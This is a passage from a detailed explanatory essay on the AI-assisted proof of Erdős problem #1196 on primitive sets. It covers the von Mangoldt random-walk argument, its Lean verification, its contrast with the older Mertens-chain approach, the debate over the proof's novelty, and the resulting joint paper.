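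Gauss can make mistakes like any AI system, but that matters little here because it only writes the code, and Lean, a separate program, rejects any proof with a gap. This is the main difference from Price's first check, where the same kind of model wrote and checked the proof.

People must still check the statement of the theorem, because it can look right but mean something different in Lean. In Lean's standard mathematical library, for example, an infinite sum that does not converge equals 0 by convention, so an upper bound on a sum could hold only because the sum is infinite. That cannot happen with #1196, since the Erdős sum of every primitive set converges. A reader must also confirm that the code defines primitive sets correctly and that the error term depends only on x. Commenters in the discussion that pr337h4m started argued over how much a Lean proof helps an amateur. Checking a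 few definitions is far easier than checking a long proof, but the reader still needs to know enough mathematics to tell what the definitions should be.

The Lean version therefore settles that #1196 is true. It does not show that the text Lichtman received was correct, because Gauss formalised what the joint paper calls "a version of our proof". A gap in the original output could have disappeared when people rewrote it. The evidence for the original text is still Lichtman's reading and the work of the others who studied it.

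Lichtman has a connection to Math, Inc., the company behind this check. On 31 March 2026, two weeks before Price's run, he gave an online talk about Gauss for the Newton Institute in Cambridge. In the abstract, *Scaling up autoformalization*, Lichtman (2026) credits Gauss with the largest single Lean proof in history and announces a free version of the tool with the words "We are also pleased to share OpenGauss". In *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, written for one of the company's investors, Dahme lists Lichtman as part of the Math, Inc. team and writes that it is the only company Tao works with.

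The company sells verification of proofs and software, so it benefits when people believe that AI can produce important mathematics that needs checking. Lichtman therefore has an interest in how the public sees this case. That is little reason to doubt that #1196 is true, since the Lean code is public and anyone can run it. It matters more when judging his praise for the proof, because no program can check whether a method is new or beautiful.

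## How the proof works

A walk that moves down from a number by repeated division follows a divisibility chain in reverse, and a primitive set contains at most one member of any such chain. The proof of #1196 combines this rule with a random walk that passes through each large number n with frequency almost exactly 1/(n log n). The Erdős sum of a primitive set of large numbers is then close to the probability that the walk meets the set, which cannot exceed 1. Alexeev and colleagues give several versions of the proof. The main version uses walks that move down from many starting points, and a shorter one uses a single walk that moves up from 1.

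### The von Mangoldt function

The von Mangoldt function Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, including p itself, and 0 for every other q, including 1. For example, Λ(2) and Λ(8) both equal log 2, while Λ(6) = 0.

The divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, of which only 2, 3 and 4 are prime powers. The values of Λ over the divisors therefore add up to

log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log(2 × 3 × 2) = log 12 ≈ 2.485.

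The same thing happens for every n. If a prime p divides n exactly v times, then each of the divisors p, p², …, pᵛ contributes log p, and together they contribute log(pᵛ). Adding this up over all the primes that divide n gives

Σ Λ(q), summed over the divisors q of n, = log n.

This is the factorisation of n into primes, written with logarithms.

### A random walk from 12

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next move depend only on the current position. Snakes and ladders is one, because how a player got to a square doesn't affect where they can go next. In the von Mangoldt chain, the positions are whole numbers, and the walk moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n until it reaches 1. The probabilities of all the moves from n add up to 1 because of the formula for log n.

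From 12 there are three possible moves:

| Divide by | Move to | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12 ≈ 0.442 |
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.279 |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.279 |

From 4 the walk goes to 2 or to 1, with probability one half each. From 6 it goes to 2 with probability 0.613 and to 3 with probability 0.387. From 2 or 3 it can only go to 1.

For the primitive set {4, 6}, a walk from 12 visits 4 with probability 0.442 and 6 with probability 0.279, for a total of 0.721. With the remaining probability of 0.279, the walk goes straight from 12 to 3 and misses both members. The total is higher for {3, 4}, at 0.829, because the walk can reach 3 either directly or through 6.

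No primitive set can have a total above 1. The numbers on a path form a divisibility chain, so a path can visit at most one member of a primitive set. For example, a path that contains 4 can't contain 6. Since visits to different members exclude one another, their probabilities add up to the probability that one of them happens, which is at most 1. The argument fails for {6, 12}, which is not primitive. A walk from 12 always visits 12 and visits 6 with probability 0.279, so the total is 1.279.

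David Lubell used this kind of reasoning in 1966 to give a short proof of a theorem about families of sets, and it carries over easily to divisors. Suppose a walk starts at 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 and repeatedly removes one of the remaining primes, each with equal probability. It visits each of 2, 3, 5, 6, 10 and 15 with probability 1/3. Since it visits every divisor of 30 with probability at least 1/3, a primitive set of divisors of 30 has at most three members. Bounding the Erdős sum in the same way requires a walk that visits n with a probability of about 1/(n log n).

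### Choosing the starting masses

A walk from 12 visits only divisors of 12, so it gives no bound for a set that contains 5 or 7. The main proof therefore starts walks from every number between x and an upper limit X. It assigns each number n in that range a starting mass b(n). At each step, the mass at n is divided among the numbers n/q, with each receiving a share of Λ(q)/log n.

Every grain follows one path and so passes through at most one member of a primitive set A. The masses passing through the members of A therefore add up to at most the total starting mass, which does not have to equal 1.

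The upper limit X is only a convenience. If A has members beyond X, one first proves the bound for the members up to X. The bound does not depend on X, and the Erdős sum of those members approaches f(A) as X grows, so the same bound holds for f(A).

Write w(n) = 1/(n log n) for the weight of n in the Erdős sum. The aim is to choose the starting masses so that the mass passing through each n between x and X, including whatever starts there, is exactly w(n). Some of that mass arrives from multiples of n. If a mass of w(nq) passes through nq, the part of it that moves on to n is

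w(nq) × Λ(q)/log(nq) = Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)).

The starting mass at n has to make up the difference:

b(n) = w(n) − Σ Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)), summed over q from 2 to X/n.

One can determine these values from the largest number down. A number above X/2 has no larger multiple in the range, so no mass arrives there from other numbers and it starts with its full weight. Once all the numbers above n have the right mass passing through them, the formula gives n the right mass too.

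For example, with x = 4 and X = 12, the numbers from 7 to 12 start with their full weights. The number 6 has weight 0.0930 but receives 0.0094 from 12, so it starts with 0.0837. Likewise, 5 receives 0.0131 from 10, and 4 receives 0.0200 from 8 and 0.0148 from 12. The starting masses add up to 0.639, so no primitive set of numbers from 4 to 12 has an Erdős sum above 0.639. The largest sum for such a set is 0.560, for {4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11}. The difference is sand that never passes through a member of this set, such as the part that moves straight from 10 to 2.

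### Why no starting mass is negative

All this works only if b(n) is never negative. The rule that a path meets A at most once gives an upper bound for each positive mass, but for a negative mass the inequality would point the wrong way. So the mass arriving at n must never exceed w(n). After multiplying by n log n, this becomes

log n × Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) ≤ 1.

Alexeev and colleagues prove this for the sum over all q ≥ 2, which is more than they need, since b(n) includes only the terms up to X/n.

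The proof uses some calculus. For any a > 1, the integral of u × a⁻ᵘ over u from 0 to infinity equals 1/log² a. Applying this with a = nq gives

Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) = ∫₀^∞ u n⁻ᵘ S(u) du, where S(u) = Σ Λ(q)/q^(1+u).

If S(u) is at most 1/u, the required inequality follows, because the right-hand side is then at most the integral of n⁻ᵘ, which is 1/log n.

The bound on S(u) comes from the Riemann zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, for s greater than 1. Differentiating each term gives −ζ′(s) = Σ (log n)/nˢ. Each log n is the sum of Λ(q) over the divisors q of n, so writing n = qm factors the series into Σ Λ(q)/qˢ times ζ(s). So S(u) = −ζ′(1 + u)/ζ(1 + u).

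Now take the same series with alternating signs,

η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + … = (1 − 2^(1−s)) ζ(s).

This function increases with s. One way to see it is to write η(s) as the average value of 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), where y is a positive random number drawn from the gamma distribution with parameter s. Raising s has the same effect as adding another positive random amount to y, which makes the average larger. Since η increases, the derivative of log η(s) is not negative, and at s = 1 + u this means that

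S(u) ≤ log 2/(2ᵘ − 1) ≤ 1/u.

The second inequality holds because 2ᵘ is at least 1 + u log 2. At u = 1 the three quantities are about 0.570, 0.693 and 1, so neither inequality is tight there.

### Adding up the starting mass

A mass of exactly w(a) passes through each member a of A, so f(A) is at most the total starting mass. The remaining step is to find that total.

All the sand starts at x or above and ends up at 1, so the total starting mass equals the mass that crosses from the range between x and X to below x. At each number r in the range, a mass of 1/(r log r) passes through, and a share Λ(q)/log r of it moves to r/q. Counting only the moves that end below x gives

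f(A) ≤ Σ 1/(r log² r) × Λ(q), summed over r from x to X and divisors q of r with r/q < x.

It helps to sort these moves by where they land. If a move lands at n, it started at r = nq for some q ≥ x/n. Dropping the limit X can only add positive terms, so

f(A) ≤ Σ (1/n) × [ Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)), over q ≥ x/n ], summed over n < x.

To estimate the part in brackets, one uses another theorem of Mertens, by which the sum of Λ(q)/q over q up to t is log t plus an error that stays bounded. The sum of 1/q up to t behaves in the same way, so on average one can treat Λ(q) as if it were 1. The bracket is then close to

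∫ dt/(t log²(nt)), from x/n to infinity, = ∫ dv/v², from log x to infinity, = 1/log x,

with the substitution v = log(nt). The function 1/log²(nt) decreases as t grows, so the bounded error in Mertens' theorem changes the result by at most a constant times its first value, 1/log² x.

The answer does not depend on n, so each n below x receives a mass of about 1/(n log x). If x is one million, a grain of sand that lands below x is about as likely to land below 1,000 as between 1,000 and one million, because the sum of 1/n is about the same over both ranges.

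The sum of 1/n over all n below x is log x plus a bounded error. Writing O(…) for an error of at most a constant times the quantity in brackets, one gets

f(A) ≤ (log x + O(1)) × (1/log x + O(1/log² x)) = 1 + O(1/log x).

This proves #1196. It also gives a rate at which the error vanishes, which the conjecture did not ask for.

### The same proof as a flow

A contributor to Bloom's forum recast the proof as a flow that needs no starting masses. A flow of Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)) runs from each number nq down to n. The total flow out of n is exactly w(n), and by Mertens' theorem the total flow into n is also w(n), up to an error of at most a constant times 1/(n log² n).

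Now take the region of all numbers that are at least x and divide some member of A. Each member of A is in the region, but none of its larger multiples are. If a proper multiple of a member a were in the region, that multiple would divide another member b, so a would divide b. All the flow into a therefore comes from outside the region, and the total inflow is at least f(A), up to the small errors. Any divisor of a number in the region is also in the region if it is at least x, so the flow that leaves the region can only go to numbers below x. By the calculation in the main proof, this outflow is at most 1 + O(1/log x).

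Inflow and outflow can differ only by the errors at individual numbers. These errors sum to O(1/log x) over all n ≥ x, which again gives #1196. This version needs only Mertens' theorem, not the exact inequality behind the starting masses, because it allows small imbalances. The contributor noted that the argument uses the primitivity of A "in exactly one decisive place", where the members of A receive all their flow from outside A.

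### A walk upwards from 1

The downward walks need many starting points because there is no largest number to start from. Alexeev and colleagues also reverse the direction, which lets them start a single walk at 1. For this they replace w(n) by the weight that Sawin and Barreto found, ν(n), with ν(1) = 1 and

ν(n) = ∫₁^∞ (log n)/(ζ(s) nˢ) ds for n > 1.

This weight is invariant under the von Mangoldt chain. If a mass of ν(m) sits at every number m and all of it moves down one step, the mass that arrives at n is exactly ν(n). To check this for n > 1, substitute the formula for ν into the sum over all the multiples nq:

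Σ ν(nq) × Λ(q)/log(nq) = ∫₁^∞ n⁻ˢ × (1/ζ(s)) × (−ζ′(s)/ζ(s)) ds.

The product of the last two factors is the derivative of 1/ζ(s). For n > 1, integrating by parts gives ν(n), since 1/ζ(s) is 0 at s = 1 and n⁻ˢ vanishes at infinity. For n = 1, the integral is the total increase of 1/ζ(s), which rises from 0 to 1.

The upward walk moves from n to nq with probability

(ν(nq)/ν(n)) × Λ(q)/log(nq).

Invariance means that these probabilities add up to 1. The walk starts at 1, and the probability that it ever visits n is exactly ν(n). To prove this, suppose it already holds for all smaller numbers. The walk must arrive at n from n/q for some prime power q. It visits n/q with probability ν(n/q) and then moves to n with probability (ν(n)/ν(n/q)) × Λ(q)/log n. In the product, ν(n/q) cancels, so adding over all q gives

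ν(n) × Σ Λ(q)/log n = ν(n).

An upward path is also a divisibility chain and meets a primitive set at most once. Therefore

Σ ν(a) ≤ 1, summed over all members a of A,

for every primitive set A, with no condition on the size of its members and no error term. The limit of 1 in #1196 is the total probability that the walk meets the set.

To return to the Erdős sum, one compares ν(n) with w(n). For s just above 1, 1/ζ(s) is close to (s − 1) − γ(s − 1)², where γ is Euler's constant. Putting this into the integral gives

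ν(n) = w(n) × (1 − 2γ/log n + O(1/log² n)).

At n = 10^100, the two weights differ by about half a percent. It follows that f(A) ≤ 1 + 2γ/log x + O(1/log² x) if every member of A is at least x. For small numbers, the weights differ much more. For example, the upward walk visits 2 with probability about 0.29, while 1/(2 log 2) is about 0.72. This is why the primes can have an Erdős sum of 1.6366 even though their values of ν add up to at most 1.

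### Where the invariant weight comes from

The formula for ν has a probabilistic meaning. Suppose each prime p has an endless row of independent clocks, each still running at time s with probability p⁻ˢ. At any time s > 1, let the exponent of p be the number of running clocks ahead of the first stopped one in its row. Multiplying the resulting prime powers gives a random whole number, which equals n with probability 1/(ζ(s)nˢ). At s = 2, for instance, it is 1 with probability 0.608 and 12 with probability 0.0042. When s is very close to 1, it is usually enormous. As time passes, clocks stop and the number falls repeatedly, each time to one of its divisors, until it reaches 1.

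Suppose the number is currently 12 = 2² × 3. Then the first two clocks for 2 and the first clock for 3 are running. A clock for p stops at the rate log p, so the total rate is log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. If the clock for 3 stops first, the number falls to 4. If the second clock for 2 stops first, one factor of 2 disappears and the number falls to 6. If the first clock for 2 stops first, the second one no longer counts, so both factors of 2 disappear and the number falls to 3. The probabilities of falling to 4, 6 and 3 are 0.442, 0.279 and 0.279, the same as in the von Mangoldt chain.

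While the number equals n, it changes at rate log n. The probability that it ever equals n is therefore the integral of log n × 1/(ζ(s)nˢ) over s from 1 to infinity, which is ν(n).

The move from 12 to 3 jumps over 6. On Bloom's forum, Tao considered a walk that avoids such jumps by removing only one prime at a time. From 12 it would go to 6 with probability 0.558 and to 4 with probability 0.442. This walk never jumps over the set of numbers with exactly k prime factors. Barreto found an explicit invariant weight for it whose total over each of these sets is exactly 1.

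That weight depends on how often each prime divides n. If 2 divides n exactly three times, the weight contains an extra factor of 1/(1 × 2 × 3), or 1/6. The weight can therefore be much smaller than 1/(n log n), even for arbitrarily large n, so a bound on its total does not immediately give #1196. Sawin pointed out that these walks have many invariant weights, so a better one may exist for the prime-by-prime walk, but it might not have a simple formula.

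He also explained why the von Mangoldt chain avoids the problem. The probability of moving from nq to n is Λ(q)/log(nq), which depends on q and the size of n but not on the prime factors of n. A weight that depends only on the size of n can therefore reproduce itself from one step to the next. In the walk that removes single primes, the probability of moving from np to n depends on how many times p divides n, so the weight depends on this too.

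### What GPT wrote and what people added

The von Mangoldt chain was prominent in the proof Price received, but the people who edited the proof supplied much of the framework around the chain. When Tao announced the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, he wrote that the switch to this chain had come from the AI-assisted proofs, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here".

The paper's AI disclosure lists the inequality that keeps the starting masses from being negative among the main human contributions to the new proof of #164. However, a forum contributor who worked backwards from GPT's proof of #1196, with help from another GPT model, arrived at the same inequality as a condition that proof needed. Most likely, GPT's original text already relied on some form of the inequality, and people later found the clean, exact version.

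That contributor also suggested how the model might have found the von Mangoldt function. Suppose the walk moves from n to n/q with probability c(q)/C(n), where C(n) is the sum of c(q) over the divisors q of n. The inequality simplifies well if C(n) = log n, and then c must be the von Mangoldt function, because no other function has divisor sums equal to log n for every n. This is a plausible route from the target weight 1/(n log n) to the right walk, but it is a reconstruction. According to Tao, the last attempts in the published summary of the model's reasoning used weights closer to the older ones that gave the bound of e^γ.

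Almost all of Arb Research's ten repeat runs also tried to build a random chain that visits each number with a suitable probability, and many used the name "Lubell method" for this. None emphasised the von Mangoldt chain, but several reached the exact inequality Σ ν(a) ≤ 1, and two used random clocks. Tao then worked out that the clocks produce the von Mangoldt chain with random waiting times between its moves, so those two proofs describe the same process as the one Price received.

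### A sharper error term

The main proof shows only that the error is at most some constant times 1/log x. Nat Sothanaphan later analysed a variant of it with GPT and, as Alexeev and colleagues report, obtained

f(A) ≤ 1 + γ/log x + O(1/log² x).

The leading error is γ/log x, half the 2γ/log x in the version with the upward walk. At x = one million, these are about 0.042 and 0.084. The constant γ comes from the total starting mass, because the sum of 1/n over n below x is closer to log x + γ than to log x, and dividing by log x gives 1 + γ/log x.

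The true error may be far smaller than 1/log x. The sums for numbers with exactly k prime factors fall short of 1 by an amount that shrinks like k²/2ᵏ, much faster than 1/log x when x = 2ᵏ. Alexeev and colleagues think it natural to conjecture a better error term for all primitive sets, but say a proof might need to assume the Riemann hypothesis. They also doubt that the von Mangoldt chain is the right tool, because a walk that can jump over a primitive set loses some of its probability.

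## Lichtman's judgement that the method was new and the proof excellent

Lichtman praised the proof on X in April 2026, soon after Price announced it. He wrote that he had read GPT's argument and "would say this is a Book Proof of the result", according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Mathematicians call an exceptionally short and elegant argument a Book proof, after the Book in which Erdős said God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem. Lichtman added that Bloom had wondered whether this was the first Book proof from an AI.

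Also on X, Castelvecchi reports, Lichtman compared the proof to AI finding a new chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". He wrote that GPT had rejected a "gambit" implicit in all work on the subject since Erdős's 1935 paper. On Bloom's forum he called the optimisation problem in his own unfinished plan for #1196 a "Gordian knot", and said it was satisfying to see the new approach cut it. In a July 2026 post about Erdős problem #119, he recalled that he had at first doubted the proof of #1196 because it was so short, and had then been elated.

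The Book remark is about the argument, not the text Price received, which Lichtman thought poorly written. Physics World puts the argument at less than a page, and the version that treats the proof as a flow takes a few lines. A contributor to Bloom's forum explained that so little is needed because the von Mangoldt function fixes both the flow out of each number and the total flow past x. Whether that earns the proof a place in the Book is a matter of taste, but it is easier to test whether the method was new, because one can compare it with the older proofs.

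### The Mertens chain

Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at #1196 "just collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". When he announced the paper by Alexeev and colleagues in May, he identified that move as using what they call the Mertens chain. This chain was implicit in much of the earlier work, though earlier authors did not describe it as a random walk.

When it goes down, the Mertens chain always divides a number by its largest prime factor. From 618 = 2 × 3 × 103 it moves to 6, then to 2, then to 1. From 618, the von Mangoldt chain moves to 6 with probability 0.72, to 206 with probability 0.17, and to 309 with probability 0.11.

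Going up, the Mertens chain is random. From n, the walk runs through the primes in order, starting with the largest prime factor P(n), and accepts each prime p with probability 1/p. It multiplies n by the first prime it accepts and starts again from there. From 1 it begins with the prime 2, so it moves to 2 with probability 1/2, to 3 with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and to 5 with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 1/15. To visit 6, it has to go to 2 and then accept 3 after rejecting 2, which has probability 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. In general it visits n with probability

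(1/n) × the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p smaller than P(n).

This is the density of the family of n in Erdős's 1935 argument. The densities for 4, 5 and 6 added up to 0.4, which is also the probability that the upward Mertens walk meets the set {4, 5, 6}. Erdős's observation that the families do not overlap corresponds to the fact that a path meets a primitive set at most once.

The Mertens walk visits some numbers far too often and others not often enough. By Mertens' theorem, it visits a number n whose largest prime factor P(n) is large with probability about 1/(e^γ n log P(n)), while the weight of n in the Erdős sum is 1/(n log n). It visits 64, whose only prime factor is 2, with probability 0.0156, about four times its weight. It visits 206 = 2 × 103 with probability 0.00058, only 63 percent of its weight. For large numbers that are barely bigger than their largest prime factor,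 this ratio falls to e^−γ, or about 56 percent. A primitive set might consist mostly of such numbers, so the walk gives only an upper bound of about e^γ ≈ 1.781 on the Erdős sum.

Tao attributed the bias to repeatedly removing the largest prime factor, which tends to leave numbers whose largest remaining prime factor is unusually small for their size. The von Mangoldt chain is also more likely to remove large primes, but it does not always remove the largest, and that is enough to eliminate the bias.

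| | Mertens chain | von Mangoldt chain |
|---|---|---|
| Move down from n | always to n/P(n) | to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n |
| Probability that the upward walk visits n, when n and P(n) are large | about 1/(e^γ n log P(n)) | about 1/(n log n) |
| Resulting bound for sets of large numbers | e^γ ≈ 1.781 | 1 |

### Why the Mertens chain cannot do better

Lichtman had proved in 2022 that this approach cannot improve on e^γ. The Mertens walk only multiplies by primes at least as large as those already present, so each number on a path belongs to the family of every earlier one. A path therefore meets a set at most once if no member of the set lies in the family of another. Lichtman calls such sets L-primitive, with L for "lexicographic". They need not be primitive, as {3, 6} shows, and by his Proposition 5.3 their Erdős sums can come arbitrarily close to e^γ even when all their members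 are large.

The construction of a set with such a large sum starts with a typical huge number n. It uses the prime factors p of n for which the product of all smaller prime factors is at most p^0.01. A 1977 theorem of Bovey implies that almost every n has such primes, and that their number grows in proportion to log log n. Multiplying the prime factors of n up to and including the largest such p gives a number b.

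Doing this for almost all n gives a collection of numbers b. Discarding each b that lies in the family of a smaller one leaves an L-primitive set whose families still contain almost every whole number, so their densities add up to 1. Every remaining b has log b at most 1.01 × log P(b), so the wasteful step in Erdős's argument, replacing log b by log P(b), loses at most 1 percent here. The Erdős sum is therefore at least about 1.781/1.01 ≈ 1.763, and exponents smaller than 0.01 bring it closer to e^γ.

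So nobody could have proved #1196 using only the fact that a Mertens path meets the set at most once. Lichtman knew this, and wrote in 2022 that the result "further highlights the subtlety" of #164. With hindsight, the result was also a reason to try a different walk.

Lichtman's extra families had already brought the bound down to 1.399 with the old opening, and nobody knows whether his plan for the k largest prime factors would have reached 1 as k grew. "Slight wrong turn" seems a fair description, because the old opening still allowed progress but made it much harder.

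### Was the wrong turn probability?

Press accounts contradict each other on what GPT did differently. Castelvecchi writes that earlier attempts began by restating the problem in terms of probability, whereas GPT solved it in its original terms. Physics World goes further and attributes the probabilistic framing to Erdős, although his statement of the problem contains no probability. According to heise online, the surprise was that GPT introduced probability, through Markov chains.

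Both versions are partly right. Lichtman wrote in his chess post that people had been tempted to move from analysis to probability, and that GPT had shown how to stay within analysis by using the von Mangoldt function. The density of a family is the chance that a random whole number belongs to it, so the older argument is about a random number. The new argument can be written with sums alone, but it is easiest to understand as a statement about a random path. Tao told Castelvecchi that GPT's solution had implicitly established a link between numbers and probability, which is consistent with both versions.

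Tao's first explanation on the forum was different. He thought that the literature had begun by moving the problem to a continuous setting, while the AI runs had stayed with whole numbers. Another contributor objected that Erdős and Lichtman had both sorted whole numbers into sets, which is not continuous. The paper by Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong does use an integral, but it gives a better estimate for the numbers with exactly k prime factors than the new method can. The contributor suggested that the old approach was, if anything, "too discrete", because it assigned each number wholly to one set when it should have spread weight over many.

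Tao then restated the point, saying that the older arguments tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new ones track all its prime factors. Lichtman replied that these were exactly his thoughts in different language, and that his proof of #164 had gone one step in that direction by using the second-largest prime factor. Tao's version fits the calculation best. The Mertens walk visits 64 too often and 206 too rarely because only the largest prime factor determines where it goes next.

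Lichtman's remaining explanation is "human aesthetics". The von Mangoldt function does look odd at first, as he pointed out, but there is no sign that anyone considered this walk for #1196 and rejected it as ugly. A simpler explanation is that people had little reason to question starting with the Mertens chain, because it kept producing results. It led to Erdős's theorem in 1935, Lichtman and Pomerance's bound e^γ and, with Lichtman's additions, a proof of #164.

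### What was already known

None of the main ingredients was new. Scientific American describes the von Mangoldt formula for log n as well known in related parts of mathematics.

The rule about paths comes from combinatorics. Lubell used it to prove Sperner's 1928 theorem, which gives the largest number of subsets of an n-element set that one can choose so that none contains another. For four elements the answer is six. The divisors of 30 correspond to the three-element case, with the primes 2, 3 and 5 as the elements. Koichi Yamamoto and Lev Meshalkin found closely related results, and mathematicians call the general inequality LYM after the three of them.

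There was also a general reason to expect a proof of this kind. In 1986 Richard Stanley proved a theorem about partially ordered sets, which are collections where some pairs are comparable, as numbers are when one divides the other. Tao used this theorem to derive a duality in his post announcing the joint paper. Suppose every number has a weight, and no primitive set has a total weight above M. Then one can always distribute a mass of at most M over divisibility chains so that the chains through each number together carry at least its weight.

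The numbers from 4 to 12 illustrate this. The largest Erdős sum of a primitive set in that range is 0.560, for {4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11}, but the von Mangoldt walk only gave an upper bound of 0.639. The duality guarantees a better choice of chains, which is easy to find here: {4, 8}, {5, 10}, {6, 12}, {7}, {9} and {11}. Each chain gets the weight of its smallest number. These weights are 0.180, 0.124, 0.093, 0.073, 0.051 and 0.038, which add up to about 0.560. The chains also cover 8, 10 and 12, since each weighs less than the number it is paired with.

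So if #1196 was true, suitable chains had to exist for every bound above 1. But the duality gives no method for finding them, and they might have had no usable description. The hard part was to specify a particular random walk and prove that it visits every large number often enough.

Tao also found walks through the divisors of numbers elsewhere in the literature. Number theorists who study averages over short intervals use an identity of Olivier Ramaré, which amounts to removing one of a number's distinct prime factors at random. That walk does not come close to preserving the weight 1/(n log n), so it would not have helped with #1196. Richard Arratia, Andrew Barbour and others had studied the random whole number that equals n with probability 1/(ζ(s)nˢ), but only for one value of s at a time. The AI proofs and the people analysing them added a natural way to join these random numbers into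 a single chain as s changes. Tao wrote that it "seems that Markov divisibility processes are secretly present" in much of analytic number theory.

### What was new

The proof was new in combining a Lubell-style random walk along divisors with probabilities set by the von Mangoldt function, so that the walk visits every large n with probability close to 1/(n log n). Tao wrote in May that the earlier literature had not explicitly used Markov chains to control primitive sets. By the start of June, the discussion on Bloom's site had turned up the related work described above but no earlier use of this walk on the problem. This is fairly good evidence that the combination was new, because several of the people looking knew the subject well and Tao had also had an AI model search for related work.

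Kevin Barreto, who forwarded the proof to Lichtman, agreed that the step was new. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that he called the use of a Markov chain a creative step that people had overlooked despite years of work, and that he expected to join OpenAI's AI for Science team soon. Both he and Lichtman, who had a tie to Math, Inc., had something to gain from the story, but the comparison with the Mertens chain does not depend on their word.

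Lichtman's claim was narrower than those in some of the headlines. According to a participant in an online discussion of his posts, he preferred to call the proof "clever" and would not call it "original". Another participant took "original" to mean introducing new concepts. By that definition Lichtman was right, because GPT's proof of #1196 needs only functions and theorems that a graduate student in number theory would know. Andrew Wiles, by contrast, had to develop new tools to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, an example given in Physics World. People working with several AI-generated proofs later developed the zeta process and the general theory of these walks.

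### How much the result matters

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. Castelvecchi describes Litt as critical of the hype and relatively unimpressed by what AI had achieved in mathematics by May 2026, though Litt thought the sceptics were wrong about its potential. Litt was less enthusiastic than Lichtman, but their views hardly conflict, because Litt was judging how much the theorem matters to mathematicians in general, while Lichtman's Book remark was about the quality of the proof.

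Tao raised a different doubt, that the problem might have been "easier than expected". At first he thought the AI had in some sense been "lucky", because nearby choices of walk lead to weights with awkward extra factors. The ten repeat runs led him to conclude instead that several natural approaches made the problem "actually quite tractable".

Lichtman replied that #1196 had not lacked attention. He had discussed it often with Maynard and had consulted Pomerance, Andrew Granville, Jacob Fox and others. He thinks the proof looks strikingly compact only in hindsight, and that the construction that works is "quite special among many similar variations". The repeat runs are weaker evidence against that last point than they seem, because several of them led back to the same weight or the same chain, so there may be one good construction that can be reached in several ways. The experts' failure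 shows that the idea was hard to think of for people who already knew the standard opening, but it could still have been easy to carry out.

Tao told Scientific American that "the jury is still out" on the long-term significance. He was more positive on the forum, where he wrote that a closer link between Markov processes and the anatomy of integers, the study of how prime factors are distributed in typical numbers, would be a contribution "well beyond" this one problem. In support, he sketched new proofs of some classical results, including the Hardy–Ramanujan law, by which a typical number n has about log log n prime factors. These sketches gave the results only in a weaker form, for a particular way of averaging over the whole numbers. They suggest that the random process is convenient to work with, but not yet that it can settle questions in that field which other methods could not.

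Within the study of primitive sets the answer came much faster, because by early May the same method had proved several other open conjectures.

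## April and May 2026: the joint paper built on the method

Lichtman responded most fully to the proof by using its method. At the start of May 2026, about three weeks after Price's run, he and seven others posted a paper that uses random walks along divisors to prove #1196 and three more open conjectures. The paper also gives shorter proofs of two known theorems, one of them Lichtman's own.

### From a forum thread to a paper

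The paper grew out of the comments on Bloom's site. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on AI-generated science, Sothanaphan and Lichtman interpreted GPT's approach and rewrote it so that people could read it. Others tried variants of the walk, and a separate thread produced a proof of #1217.

Besides Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao, the authors are Boris Alexeev of OpenAI, Yanyang Li of Southeast University in Nanjing, Jibran Iqbal Shah of the University of Toronto and Quanyu Tang of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Only Price lists no institution. The paper credits Sawin, Lowther and Sothanaphan each with a specific result, but they are not authors.

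The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 Pro took about 30 minutes to write up its own solution as a paper. The paper by Alexeev and colleagues took weeks, and when Tao announced it on 4 May, he called it a work in progress that they had released early because of public interest. They planned to look for more applications and formalise more of the results in Lean before submitting it to a journal. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a June paper about an AI system that formalises research papers, uses #1196, #164 and #1217 as test cases. Its plan for #1196 has 44 proof steps, and its joint plan for the other two has 147.

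### A shorter proof of #164

In the upward version of the proof of #1196, a single walk starts at 1. For #164, Alexeev and colleagues start walks at the primes instead. With w(n) = 1/(n log n) as before, a mass of w(p) starts at each prime p, so the total starting mass is the Erdős sum of the primes, about 1.6366. If a mass of exactly w(n) also passes through every composite number n, #164 follows, because each path meets a primitive set at most once.

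To find such a walk, they first design a downward walk that stops when it reaches a prime, then reverse it. The von Mangoldt chain almost works, but it can jump from a power of a prime straight to 1. From 8, for example, it moves to 4, 2 or 1 with probability 1/3 each. They replace the move to 1 with a move to the prime itself, so the new walk goes from 8 to 4 with probability 1/3 and to 2 with probability 2/3. In general, it moves from pᵏ to p with probability 2/k, and to each power of p in between with probability 1/k. Other composite numbers need no change, since the chain divides only by prime powers and so cannot take a number with two different prime factors to 1 in one step.

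Let P(m → n) be the probability of moving down from m to n. The reversed walk moves up from n to m with probability

(w(m)/w(n)) × P(m → n).

These probabilities must not add up to more than 1. If they add up to less, the walk simply ends at n with the remaining probability. The condition is therefore

Σ w(m) × P(m → n) ≤ w(n), summed over the multiples m of n other than n itself.

Alexeev and colleagues call a weight w sub-invariant if no number n receives more than w(n) when every number m holds a mass of w(m) and the mass at each composite number moves down one step.

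When n is composite, this is the same inequality that kept the starting masses from being negative in the proof of #1196. A prime p also receives the redirected mass. The share that used to go from pᵏ to 1 is w(pᵏ)/k, which equals w(p)/(k² p^(k−1)). As a fraction of w(p), the total arriving at p is therefore

log p × Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(pq)) + Σ 1/(k² p^(k−1)), with the second sum over k ≥ 2.

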